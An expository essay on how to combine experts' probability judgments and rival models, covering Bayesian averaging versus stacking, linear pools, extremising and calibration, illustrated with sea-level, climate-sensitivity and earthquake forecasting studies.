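*On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) stresses that ordinary model averaging assumes the 𝓜-closed case, in which one of the candidate models is true. The standard software makes this assumption by default. The linear pool makes it too, if each weight is interpreted as the probability that one expert's account is the true one. Oakley (2009), in *An Overview of Structural Model Uncertainty*, considers it meaningless to give a model a probability in the 𝓜-open case, where none of the candidates is true.

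If the analyst averages anyway, the weights tend to concentrate on one wrong model. Yao and colleagues show this with data from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst's eight models have the same standard deviation but whole-number means from 1 to 8. If the sample mean is 3.4, the odds favouring 3 over 4 are e^(0.1n), where n is the number of observations. That is less than 3 to 1 after ten observations and about 22,000 to 1 after a hundred, so the analyst becomes almost certain of a false model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise warns that in automated research, posterior probability can concentrate on the nearest model without showing that the model is true.

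*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) also notes that a fresh sample from the same source can shift the weight to a different model. If the true mean were 3.5, halfway between two candidates, one of them would get more than 99% of the weight in about two thirds of samples of 100, and each would be equally likely to get it.

Climate scientists have used judgment to deal with an incomplete list of models. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected warming of 2.6 to 4.8°C by 2100 under high emissions. That range covers 90% of a distribution fitted to the results of many climate models. But the models share biases, so the panel called the range only "likely" (a chance of at least 66%). This allows up to 24 percentage points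 more probability for warming outside the range than the fitted distribution does.

Draper considered reserving some probability for a model called "other" but could not say how much, or which outcomes it should go to. Oil price forecasts show how hard that is. In 1980 a working group at Stanford ran ten economic models under twelve scenarios. Under the main scenario, the models' equal-weight average for 1986 was about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper's reanalysis used all twelve scenarios and allowed for forecasting error, which widened the range to $20 to $92, but $13 was still below the 1st percentile of the resulting distribution.

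Two papers treat this leftover doubt as a separate category. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes risk within one fully specified model from the possibility that the truth lies outside the whole set of models. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls the things nobody thought to put in a model "ontological uncertainty" and argues that statistics gives them too little weight. Checking whether a result holds under other models doesn't help much, because the analyst can only try models from the class already assumed.

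### Weighting models by their forecasts

Stacking drops the question of which model is true and asks which combination forecasts best. The analyst removes one observation, fits each model to the rest, and records the probability density each model gives to the missing observation. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst chooses the weights that maximise the average log score of the combined forecast:

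maximise (1/n) × Σᵢ log( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | the other data, model k) )

Stacking also produces a linear pool, but it gives a model weight for improving the combined forecast, so two wrong models can share the weight if they err in different directions. In the example with eight models, stacking settles on a combination of models, while Bayesian averaging settles on the model with mean 3. Yao and colleagues also added duplicates of the model with mean 4. Each copy increased that model's weight in the Bayesian average and made the average's forecasts worse, but the stacked forecast did not change. Stacking therefore avoids Tukey's problem and the similar problem that arises when a panel organiser invites ten more members of one camp.

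*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) extends stacking to statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect any of them to be true. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) re-estimates the stacking weights at each point in time as new outcomes arrive.

*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking gives the best Bayesian answer in the 𝓜-complete case, but the proof does not extend to the 𝓜-open case. The greater obstacle for expert panels is the lack of outcomes. With a single observation, stacking gives all the weight to the model that gave that observation the highest density. Yao and colleagues found the scores unreliable when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter, and a question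 about one lake or one century may have no observations. Oakley's slides suggest that, without data, weighting models becomes a problem of weighting experts.

Sometimes an analyst can find more data elsewhere. Page (2025), in *At the Testing Frontier*, recommends testing earthquake models over a larger region, "trading space for time". The 93-year comparison included enough large earthquakes to be informative because it covered the whole western United States. This approach assumes that the faults are alike, which an expert who thinks one fault is unusual may not accept.

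### Hard cases

In the discussion of Draper's paper, John Pratt argued that structural and parameter uncertainty differ only in mathematical form. An analyst can often build a larger model that contains both rivals, with a parameter that moves between them. Draper prefers this where possible, as do Yao and colleagues. But averaging the experts' values for that parameter is not always safe, because the outcome may jump between those values rather than change smoothly. Suppose a larger lake model has a parameter for how strongly algae shade the plants, and the lake settles clear below 0.6 and murky above it. Camp A sets the parameter at 0.2 and camp B at 0.9. The average, 0.55, is a legitimate value, but it gives camp A's forecast of a clear lake. If the threshold were 0.5, the same average would give camp B's forecast of a murky one.

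The American earthquake model has an adjustable parameter of this kind, the b-value on individual faults, which can range from 0, where large ruptures are as common as smaller ones, to 1. *Bayesian on-fault b-value estimates inferred from paleoseismology and the NSHM23-WUS model* (Milner, Page and Field, 2026) updates that range using geological evidence of past earthquakes. Its preliminary results favour values near 0 for the northern San Andreas fault and near 1 for the San Jacinto and Wasatch faults, so a compromise of 0.5, though a valid slope, would be a poor choice for all three.

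Nested models are harder to classify. One model is nested in another if fixing a parameter of the larger model, usually at zero, gives the smaller one. The no-effect model of the O-rings is a temperature model with a slope of zero, so the dispute could be seen as one about a number. A. P. Grieve, another discussant, explained why zero can be special. In a crossover trial, each patient takes two treatments in turn, and the effect of the first may carry over into the second period. If the carry-over is exactly zero, the statistician can compare each patient's two results directly. If it is an unknown number, the precision of the comparison depends on how much patients differ, and the design loses its main advantage.

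A practical test is whether any expert believes an effect is exactly zero. An engineer who thinks temperature matters only a little will spread some probability around zero, so the dispute is about a parameter. One who thinks no mechanism could make cold matter will put a lump of probability on zero itself, and is better treated as having a different model.

### How to recognise a structural dispute

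The most visible sign that experts disagree about a model is that their answers form clusters, especially if the gap between clusters is much wider than the ranges the experts give. After a magnitude 4.8 earthquake near Bombay Beach, California, in 2009, estimates of the probability that one of magnitude 7 or more would follow differed about 100-fold. *Characterizing the Triggering Susceptibility of Characteristic Faults* (Page, van der Elst and Shaw, 2017) traces the difference to whether the forecaster used characteristic distributions. But experts' answers can also cluster because they share a dataset, and the answers of two camps can merge into a single peak.

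A summary of the panel's uncertainty may not reveal the split either. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a learner who knows that an event's probability is either 0 or 1 but not which. Some definitions make this the greatest possible uncertainty because the two remaining answers are as far apart as they can be, while others make it very small because only two answers remain. *Position* (2026), on scientific discovery, warns that a single interval can suggest that researchers need only more data, when they lack the assumptions needed to distinguish one structure from another.

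How experts respond to new data is more informative. Suppose two seismologists centre their estimates of b on 0.9 and 1.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new catalogue gives 1.0 with a standard error of 0.03. Bayes' rule moves them to about 0.99 and 1.01. Now suppose a large fault has few small earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who extrapolates from small earthquakes will lower the estimated rate of large ones. Under the characteristic hypothesis, as *Southern San Andreas Fault seismicity is consistent with the Gutenberg-Richter magnitude-frequency distribution* (2015) describes it, small earthquakes are permanently rare on such faults, so their absence is no reason to expect fewer large ones.

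Some structural disputes can't be settled by any amount of observational data. If X and Y rise and fall together, X may cause Y or Y may cause X, and both accounts can fit the correlation equally well. But they differ on what happens to Y if somebody changes X. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) examines when averaging over these two accounts leads to better decisions than picking one.

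An interviewer can also ask each expert a question that assumes the other's view is correct. A seismologist who puts b at 0.9 can say how many magnitude 7 earthquakes to expect if b is 1.1, and will give the same answer as a colleague who believes b is 1.1. But when asked how large the characteristic earthquake on a particular fault is, a seismologist who thinks the Gutenberg–Richter law holds on every fault will probably reply that there isn't one.

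## What happened when climate experts' distributions were averaged?

In 1996 the journal *Climatic Change* published *The Risk of Sea Level Rise*, a forecast by Titus and Narayanan based on the judgments of twenty scientists, along with two commentaries on whether to combine such judgments. Titus and Narayanan wanted to tell coastal planners how likely the sea was to rise by any given amount. Earlier assessments had offered low, medium and high scenarios without probabilities, and planners had generally used the medium one.

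### Twenty reviewers and one distribution

Titus, of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Narayanan started with a chain of models linking greenhouse gas emissions to warmer oceans and melting ice. They drafted probability distributions for 35 quantities in these models, then asked specialists to correct the figures in their own fields. The reviewers included leading climate modellers and builders of ice-sheet models. They also included climatologists who expected very little warming and glaciologists who thought the West Antarctic Ice Sheet might collapse, two groups that recent assessments had left out.

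Five reviewers wrote back with distributions, and thirteen gave theirs only after a telephone call. One of the climate reviewers thought the organisers' draft was close enough, so one of the eight sets of climate assumptions was the organisers' own.

Titus and Narayanan averaged the weights reviewers gave to different models, as well as their numbers. Each Antarctic reviewer divided 100% among several models of how the ice sheet would respond if the floating ice shelves around it melted. Seven of the eight reviews gave between 10% and 37% to models in which the ice sheet becomes unstable. The eighth, a joint review by Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, gave 100% to a model in which Antarctica changes little and probably lowers the sea slightly, because warmer air brings more snow. On average, the unstable models received about 23%. Wigley and Raper's model received 12.5%, although no other review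 gave it any weight.

Only Wigley and Raper supplied figures for every part of the calculation, so the study had to combine one reviewer's climate figures with another's ice figures. Titus and Narayanan counted about two hundred possible combinations. Each of their 10,000 simulations took one climate reviewer, one polar precipitation reviewer and one Antarctic reviewer, with equal weights, and used each reviewer's figures as a set. This kept connections that the reviewers had not stated. For example, reviewers who expected the ocean's overturning to slow down generally expected less warming in Greenland, and averaging each figure separately would have lost that link. The result is a linear pool of about two hundred sets of views, nearly all of which combine figures from several people.

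The pooled distribution gives a 50% chance that climate change will raise sea level by at least 34 cm by 2100, and a 1% chance that it will do so by at least 104 cm. The IPCC's *Working Group II* report for the Third Assessment presents the study's results as a single distribution, with an 80% range of 10 to 65 cm.

The reviewers split most clearly over climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In seven of the eight climate reviews, the reviewers accepted the conventional range of 1.5 to 4.5°C but disagreed about how likely it was to contain the true value. Wigley and Raper put the chance at 90%, while most of the others put it at about two in three. Robert Balling, one of the climatologists who expected little warming, instead gave a range of 0 to 0.7°C. His distribution implies a chance of less than 1 in 1,000 that the sensitivity exceeds 1.5°C.

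Balling's disagreement looks structural. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. An estimate well below that, like Balling's, implies that feedbacks such as changes in cloud reduce the warming, while the conventional range implies that they amplify it. Including Balling lowered the pooled median by about 4 cm, so the published median of 34 cm is partly a compromise between two views about whether feedbacks reduce or amplify warming.

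Titus and Narayanan also showed the results by climate reviewer. The chance of a 3-metre rise by 2200 was 7% under the assumptions of three of the reviewers and 1% under those of two others. Balling's assumptions gave a 1% chance of a rise of just 90 cm.

### The objections

Two of the journal's three referees thought the combined result was inappropriate. One, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford University, opposed publication unless Titus and Narayanan removed it. She also wrote one of the two commentaries, *Uncertainties in global climate change estimates* (1996). By Titus and Narayanan's account, she thought they should have gone back to the experts for more rounds, then either chosen the distributions themselves or reported each reviewer's results separately. She also argued that an analyst should weight models and parameter values rather than people, because otherwise adding one reviewer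 to the panel can change the answer.

Titus and Narayanan conceded that the answer depended on the panel, but replied that nobody can weight the models without at least implicitly weighting the people who propose them. They added that equal weights would be ideal if every reviewer's opinion rested on the same amount of independent information. They thought this was true in some cases, since some reviewers relied on evidence from past climates and others on simulations. It is less plausible for the reviewers who all adopted the same conventional range for climate sensitivity.

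The other commentary, Keith (1996), *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, became the standard statement of the case against pooling. Keith objected first that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is right. Balling had one eighth of the weight on climate because he supplied one of eight sets of assumptions. If the organisers had found two more climatologists who agreed with him, his view would have had three tenths, without any new evidence about clouds. *Methods for Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), from the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP), similarly notes that a lone outlier may be right and all the other experts wrong. A panel is not a random sample, so its average need not approach the truth as more experts are added.

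Keith's second objection is that an analyst may average parameters but not models. This would allow the study to average Wigley and Raper's reading of the conventional range with the other reviewers', but it counts against averaging the ice-sheet models. A 23% weight on instability reasonably summarizes the Antarctic panel's uncertainty. But the ice sheet will either be unstable or not, and the pooled median for sea level depends on that weight.

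Third, Keith thought that difficulty in combining opinions should be a "warning flag". An analyst who can't find a satisfactory way to merge two experts' opinions has learned that the experts disagree about something basic. Keith recommended changing the kind of analysis at that point rather than looking for a better formula.

Finally, whether anyone needs a combined answer depends on who will use it. Keith complained that much climate policy analysis amounted to preparing tools for "a benevolent world dictator" to do cost-benefit analysis. Such a dictator would need a single calculation from emissions to damages, with a single distribution at every step. But real climate policy comes from many governments and firms with different aims, and Keith thought other forms of analysis would usually serve them better.

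This last argument is strong against a global cost-benefit model but weaker against Titus and Narayanan, who were writing for engineers and planners with authority over particular stretches of coast. They agreed with part of it, writing that decisions about cutting emissions were unlikely to depend on whether a one-metre sea-level rise had a 1% or a 15% chance, so low and high projections would probably be enough for those decisions.

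### The expert outside everyone else's range

In *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists and plotted each one's distribution for climate sensitivity as a separate bar, without combining them. Fifteen of the bars overlapped heavily, and one sat mostly to the left of the others.

Webster and Sokolov later pooled the numbers behind the chart in *Quantifying the Uncertainty in Climate Predictions* because they needed one distribution for a climate model. They took the median of the 16 experts' 5th percentiles, the median of their 25th percentiles, and so on, a method related to quantile averaging. To show how pooling treats the outlier, expert 5, the table compares their result with the same calculation without that expert.

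| Climate sensitivity (°C) | 5th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| The other 15, lowest to highest | −1.5 to 2.0 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 6.0 | 3.5 to 7.5 |
| Pool of all 16 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Pool without expert 5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |

Removing expert 5 changes one figure by 0.1°C. Expert 5's 95th percentile is 1.2°C, the warming expected without feedbacks, so this expert was 95% sure that feedbacks do not amplify warming. All the others had medians well above 1.2°C. An equal-weight linear pool would have preserved some of this disagreement, because expert 5 alone would have contributed about 6 percentage points of probability below 1.2°C.

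The method would have ignored expert 5's answer however good the evidence behind it, and a reader of the pooled distribution would not know that anyone had dissented. Ignoring one outlier among 16 may still be good judgment, and many climate scientists would say it was in this case.

Agreement on one quantity can also hide disagreement about the underlying science. Morgan and Keith asked the same experts how the temperature difference between the poles and the equator would change. As CCSP points out, their answers varied much more than their estimates of climate sensitivity, although the two quantities are closely related. Scientists had been discussing a sensitivity of 1.5 to 4.5°C since 1979, and the experts may have agreed on it partly because it was familiar.

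Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010) repeated the exercise in *Expert Judgments About Transient Climate Response to Alternative Future Trajectories of Radiative Forcing*. They interviewed 14 experts about three scenarios for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. They again displayed each expert's distribution separately, so readers could see both agreement and disagreement. Even for a moderate increase in forcing, the experts' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8°C, and some of their middle 50% ranges did not overlap. But 13 of the 14 agreed that the chance of a "basic state change" in the climate system was at least 50% under the highest scenario.

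Even before pooling, an expert's distribution may be more precise than the expert's beliefs. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?*, first asked 29 climate scientists for percentiles of climate sensitivity, then offered them bets. For instance, a scientist whose median was 3°C could bet on the sensitivity being above 3°C or on drawing a red ball from an urn that was half red and half blue. A scientist who gave both events a 50% chance should have no preference between the bets. Five of the 29 made choices that no single probability distribution could explain. Such choices were more common among scientists who also avoided unknown odds in a standard urn test (3 of 9, against 2 of 20), which suggests that these scientists did not trust their own probabilities. The evidence is thin, with a p-value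 of 0.083.

### Morgan's advice

Morgan set out advice from these studies in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a set of slides partly based on that paper, Morgan generally recommends showing the range of the experts' judgments without combining them. If the experts use very different models of the science, Morgan warns, the combined distribution "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment". Morgan also says that analysts should definitely not combine experts' distributions if the result will go into a non-linear model, one whose output is not proportional to its input.

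To see the reason for that last rule, suppose one expert expects 1 degree of warming, another expects 5, and damage is the square of the warming. Averaging their forecasts first gives 3 degrees and a damage of 9. Calculating the damage for each expert first gives 1 and 25, which average to 13.

But it goes too far as a blanket rule. If an analyst draws values from a linear pool and runs the model on each one, half of the draws come from each expert and the average damage is the correct 13. The danger is greatest for pools that put the camps' probability in the middle. The Webster and Sokolov pool, which went straight into a climate model, is closer to that kind. A linear pool can also go wrong when the model has several uncertain inputs and the analyst pools each separately, because a simulation may then pair one expert's climate sensitivity with another expert's incompatible view of the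 oceans. Titus and Narayanan avoided this within each panel by keeping each reviewer's figures together.

Morgan has not always advised against combining. An earlier paper, *Characterizing and Dealing With Uncertainty* (Morgan, 2003), allowed analysts to analyse each model separately and then combine the results if they could spell out all the alternative models. This is the 𝓜-closed case, in which the true model is on the list. If the analysts can't assign probabilities to the models, Morgan suggested putting bounds on the possible outcomes.

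### A modern pool for the ice sheets

Experts still disagree more about ice sheets than about any other part of the sea-level problem. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), a prominent study, pooled the answers of 22 specialists in the United States and Europe. The team, which included Roger Cooke, used the seed questions of Cooke's Classical Model to weight the answers.

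The pooled estimates of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 were:

| Warming scenario | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| +2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| +5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The 95th percentile for the hotter scenario is 7.5 metres by 2200. Adding the expansion of warmer water and the melting of smaller glaciers puts the 95th percentile for total rise by 2100 above 2 metres. Bamber and colleagues recommend that planners use scenarios that high.

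Weighting by performance partly answers Keith's first objection, because a camp can't gain influence just by having more experts on the panel. It does little to answer the second, because a good score on seed questions is weak evidence about which theory of ice is correct.

The main dispute of this kind concerns ice cliffs. Some glaciologists think that if the floating shelves around Antarctica break up, they will expose cliffs too tall to support their own weight. Each collapse would uncover another tall cliff, and the ice sheet could retreat very quickly. Others doubt that the process would sustain itself. Bamber and colleagues asked experts to estimate snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea, so an expert's view on cliffs could affect the result only through the estimate of ice flow.

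In the pooled distribution, that view becomes part of a long upper tail. A 5% chance of more than 178 cm could mean that every expert gave it 5%, or that a camp with a tenth of the weight gave it 50% and everyone else gave it nearly zero. As with the flood panels, a split would be a reason to wait for research, here on cliffs, and meanwhile to build foundations that could carry a higher wall.

That research has since moved somewhat against rapid collapse. In 2024 Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to simulate Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica after the sudden loss of its ice shelf, and none of the models produced a runaway collapse of the cliffs this century. The result covers one glacier and relies on one account of how cliffs break, so it doesn't rule out the process elsewhere or after 2100. There is also no straightforward way to update the 178 cm figure in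 response, because the pooled percentile doesn't show how much of the tail came from experts who expected the cliffs to fail.

### "What should we plan for?"

People who pool expert judgments reply that coastal planners can't wait for glaciologists to agree. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, defended the ice-sheet study on these grounds. It called demands for proof "a fool’s errand" and said the relevant question was what to plan for, given the uncertainties.

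Titus and Narayanan had made the same case in 1996. In Charleston, South Carolina, installing larger drainage pipes would pay for itself if the chance of a one-foot rise within 40 years was more than 30%, but nobody had been able to tell the city whether it was. Courts and tax authorities had a similar problem valuing land that might be lost to the sea. Titus and Narayanan argued that if researchers published two hundred distributions, users would average them anyway, and probably do it badly.

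Their argument shows that the city has to make one decision, but that doesn't mean it needs one distribution. CCSP recommends first working through the implications of each expert's views to see whether the differences matter. For the Charleston pipes, this means calculating the chance of a one-foot rise under each reviewer's assumptions and comparing it with 30%. If every figure falls on the same side of 30%, the choice is clear whatever the weights. If some reviewers are at 10% and others at 60%, the engineers need weights, and a linear pool is a reasonable way to apply them, but the engineers would then know that their choice of pipe depended on how much they trusted each camp.

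## Is a pooled estimate wrong because nobody holds it?

The defence of pooling starts with people like the Charleston engineers, who belong to neither camp of sea-level experts. A camp's probability is the right one to hold if its model is right. People who don't know which model is right need a different number, and the fact that both camps would reject that number doesn't count against it.

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a simple case. Somebody makes a claim about "Cambridge", which is equally likely to mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. The claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other. A listener who can't tell which city the speaker has in mind should give it 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 55%, although nobody who knew the city would give that answer. With camps in place of cities,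 the same calculation is:

P(event) = P(camp A is right) × P(event if A is right) + P(camp B is right) × P(event if B is right)

A resident of the flood-threatened town who thinks the two river models are equally likely to be right should average their probabilities, which is a linear pool. The average is 48.9% for a flood above 5 metres and 2.3% for one between 3 and 5 metres.

The argument supports the whole two-peaked distribution, not a report that reduces it to "4 metres", because the undecided resident doesn't expect 4 metres either. It also doesn't support the logarithmic pool or quantile averaging, which put 95% of the probability on a range the resident should think very unlikely.

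### What the weights have to mean

To use the formula, readers need their own probabilities that each camp is right, and the usual sources of weights don't provide them. Counting the experts in each camp doesn't show how likely that camp is to be right, as Keith objected to the sea-level study. The scores in Cooke's Classical Model measure how well experts did on other questions, so readers need further judgment to turn them into probabilities that a theory is correct. The weights must also cover every possibility. A reader who suspects that both river models are wrong has to reserve some probability for a third model and then decide which outcomes that probability should go to, which is Draper's problem.

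Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, works out what someone must already believe about a colleague to justify the weight they give that colleague's opinion. Say Raquel gives a claim 0.4, hears that Quassim gives it 0.8, and moves to 0.5, which gives his opinion a weight of a quarter. Her odds go from 2:3 to 1:1. Bayes' rule gives the same result only if she thought Quassim was 1.5 times as likely to answer 0.8 if the claim is true as if it is false. She must also have expected his answer to average 0.4, since otherwise she should have changed her estimate before hearing it.

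Under some further assumptions, Romeijn equates the weight with the colleague's probability of voting for a claim if it is true, minus the probability of voting for it if it is false. A colleague who votes for 55% of true claims and 30% of false ones would get a weight of 0.25. Raquel could check that weight against Quassim's past votes, whereas a vague degree of trust is hard to check.

### How the weights should change

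If a weight is the probability that a camp is right, it has to change when evidence favours one camp. Raiffa's reweighting does this by multiplying each camp's weight by the probability that the camp gave to the evidence, then rescaling. With two camps, dividing one new weight by the other cancels the rescaling:

new odds on B = old odds on B × P(data if B is right) ÷ P(data if A is right)

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Evidence that both camps expected equally leaves the weights alone, however surprising it was.

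Large floods are too rare to test the river models, but the models may also differ about ordinary years. Suppose camp A's model gives the river a 10% chance of passing a low marker on the bridge in any year, and camp B's gives it 30%. Starting from equal weights, one year above the marker raises camp B's weight to 75%, and one year below it lowers the weight to 44%. After ten years the resident's probability of a flood above 5 metres depends a good deal on the count:

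| Years above the marker, out of ten | Camp B's weight | Chance of more than 5 metres | Same chance with weights fixed at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 23% | 49% |
| 3 | 82% | 80% | 49% |

The last column stays the same because neither camp has changed its forecast and the organiser hasn't changed the weights. A pool with fixed weights may have been a reasonable belief on the day of the elicitation, but it stops being reasonable once evidence comes in that one camp thought more likely than the other did.

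### The averaging guarantee

Pooling can also be defended on accuracy. Whatever happens, the averaged forecast's squared error is no larger than the average of the experts' squared errors. This holds regardless of how likely anyone thinks each camp is to be right.

Let pᵢ be expert i's forecast, p̄ the linear pool, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Each expert's error splits into two parts:

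pᵢ − y = (p̄ − y) + (pᵢ − p̄)

Squaring both sides and taking the weighted average over the experts gives

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(p̄ − y) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)

The last sum is zero because p̄ is the weighted average of the pᵢ. Rearranging what remains:

pool's squared error = experts' average squared error − variance of their forecasts

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) credits this identity to Krogh and Vedelsby in 1994, and *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for unequal weights. It is exact on every single question, with no assumption that the experts are skilled, honest or independent. Two experts who answer 0.8 and 0.2 have these squared errors:

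| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Expert who answered 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Expert who answered 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Average of the two experts | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Pool, at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The pool does better by 0.09 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts (each is 0.3 from the mean, and 0.3² = 0.09).

But one of the two experts always does much better than the pool, with an error of 0.04 against 0.25. The guarantee compares the pool with an expert picked at random, not the best one. The guaranteed improvement is also largest where the pool is least informative. When the flood camps give probabilities of 0.00003 and 0.99997 that the river will rise above 4 metres, their average squared error is about 0.5 and the pool's is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about either model and answered 0.5 would also score 0.25.

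The guarantee also depends on the penalty for mistakes. Yudkowsky (2007) objected in *The Error of Crowds* that averaging lowers squared error only because squared error is convex, meaning that it punishes one large miss more than two misses half the size. With a concave penalty, averaging would hurt. If a forecaster is paid only when the flood peaks within a metre of the estimate, the undecided resident would give an estimate of 4 metres a 2.3% chance of earning the payment, and either camp's own estimate about a 48% chance.

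The log score is another convex penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that the linear pool beats the average forecaster on this score too. On any one question, the pool's penalty also exceeds that of any expert i, including the best, by at most log(1/wᵢ), because the pool gives every outcome at least wᵢ times the probability that expert gave it. With two equally weighted camps, that limit is log 2, or 0.69.

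Updating the weights makes this protection much stronger. If the weights follow Bayes' rule, the pool's successive forecasts multiply to Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(the whole record), where wᵢ are the starting weights. The limit of 0.69 then applies to the total penalty over the whole record, however long it runs. With fixed weights, the total penalty has no such limit. If the river passes the low marker in 30 years out of 100, a fixed pool that forecasts 20% every year ends up 2.8 behind camp B, and the gap keeps growing.

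### When experts hold separate evidence

Experts often disagree because each has seen part of the evidence, not because one camp is right and the other wrong, as the undecided reader thinks. Averaging is then the wrong operation. Tammet and colleagues describe two models that start from even odds. One examines an image and the other the accompanying text, and each arrives at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The linear and logarithmic pools both stay at 0.8.

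*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves a general version of this. If forecasters hold different information and use it accurately, a pool that always falls strictly between the lowest and highest forecast is never efficient in practice, because it wastes some of their information. Romeijn cites a related result by Richard Bradley, which others have since refined. If the experts share a starting point and the reader would defer to any one of them, linear pooling is consistent with Bayes' rule only when they all give the same answer.

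The usual remedy is extremising, which pushes the pool away from the middle. One version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1:

log-odds of the extremised pool = γ × (average log-odds of the experts)

With γ = 1 this is the logarithmic pool. For two experts with independent evidence and even starting odds, γ = 2 gives the exact answer. If both experts have the same evidence, γ = 1 is right, and anything higher double-counts it. Tammet and colleagues add that if the experts have independent evidence but overstate their log-odds by a factor of k, the right value is 2/k, so experts who claim twice the log-odds their evidence justifies need no extremising.

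Rival camps have often read the same papers, so they may have little separate evidence to combine. Camps at 0.8 and 0.2 have an average log-odds of zero, so extremising leaves the pooled estimate at 0.5. With camps at 0.9 and 0.2, the logarithmic pool is 0.60, and extremising with γ = 2 raises it to 0.69. That extra confidence would make sense if the two camps held separate evidence, but not if they are interpreting the same data through different theories.

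### Calibrated experts, miscalibrated pool

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. The two models in the last example are both calibrated, but when both give an event an 80% chance, it happens 94% of the time. Their linear pool is still 80% in those cases, so it is not calibrated.

The same problem affects distributions, and it is why linear pools of well-calibrated forecasts tend to be too wide. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, proved that such pools lose calibration, and Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, gave a short proof that explains the extra width. On each question, the true value falls at some percentile of an expert's distribution, which can be written as a number from 0 to 1. A calibrated expert's percentiles spread evenly over that range, so their variance is 1/12.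 The linear pool averages the experts' cumulative curves, so its percentile on each question is the average of theirs. If the truth falls at one expert's 10th percentile and another's 60th, it falls at the pool's 35th. An average of numbers that don't always coincide varies less than the numbers themselves, so the pool's percentiles have a variance below 1/12. The truth lands near the middle of the pool too often, which means the pool is too wide.

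*Forecast combinations* draws an awkward conclusion for panel organisers. Recruiting experts with diverse views may improve the pool's best estimate and damage its distribution.

Real experts are mostly overconfident, however, so it helps that pooling widens the distribution. Hora found that an equal-weight linear pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than any of them. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the panel grew from one expert to five or six, and only modestly after that. Gneiting and Ranjan think this widening helps explain why linear pools succeed in practice.

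The theorem applies to a different sort of panel, so it does not contradict the advice to the undecided resident. Suppose the two flood camps make forecasts for many unrelated rivers, and each camp's model is right for a different half of them. Camp A is then badly calibrated, because on half of the rivers the flood peaks far above everything it expected. Camp B is just as badly calibrated, because on the other half the flood peaks far below everything it expected. Their pool is well calibrated, because the true value falls in the lower half of the pool when camp A is right and in the upper half when camp B is right, with an even spread in each. A linear pool therefore works better for rival models when one of them is right than for good forecasters who each know something different.

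### Track records

*Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared up to 21 pooling methods on three sets of questions. In one set, participants estimated whether each of 25 published findings in social and behavioural science would replicate. The other two sets had 155 and 304 questions, mostly about world politics, from an American intelligence forecasting tournament.

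An extremised average did best on at least three of four measures in every set, and the simple average did worst on at least two. But the margins were small. Brier scores, a form of squared error, ranged from 0.06 to 0.08 across methods in the largest set and from 0.11 to 0.15 in the smallest, and Hanea and colleagues caution against ranking methods on such differences. They also chose how strongly to extremise after seeing the outcomes. On the replication questions the adjustment was drastic, turning an average of 0.6 into 0.77 and one of 0.7 into 0.94. It improved the scores because the simple average was already on the correct side of 0.5 more than 84% of the time.

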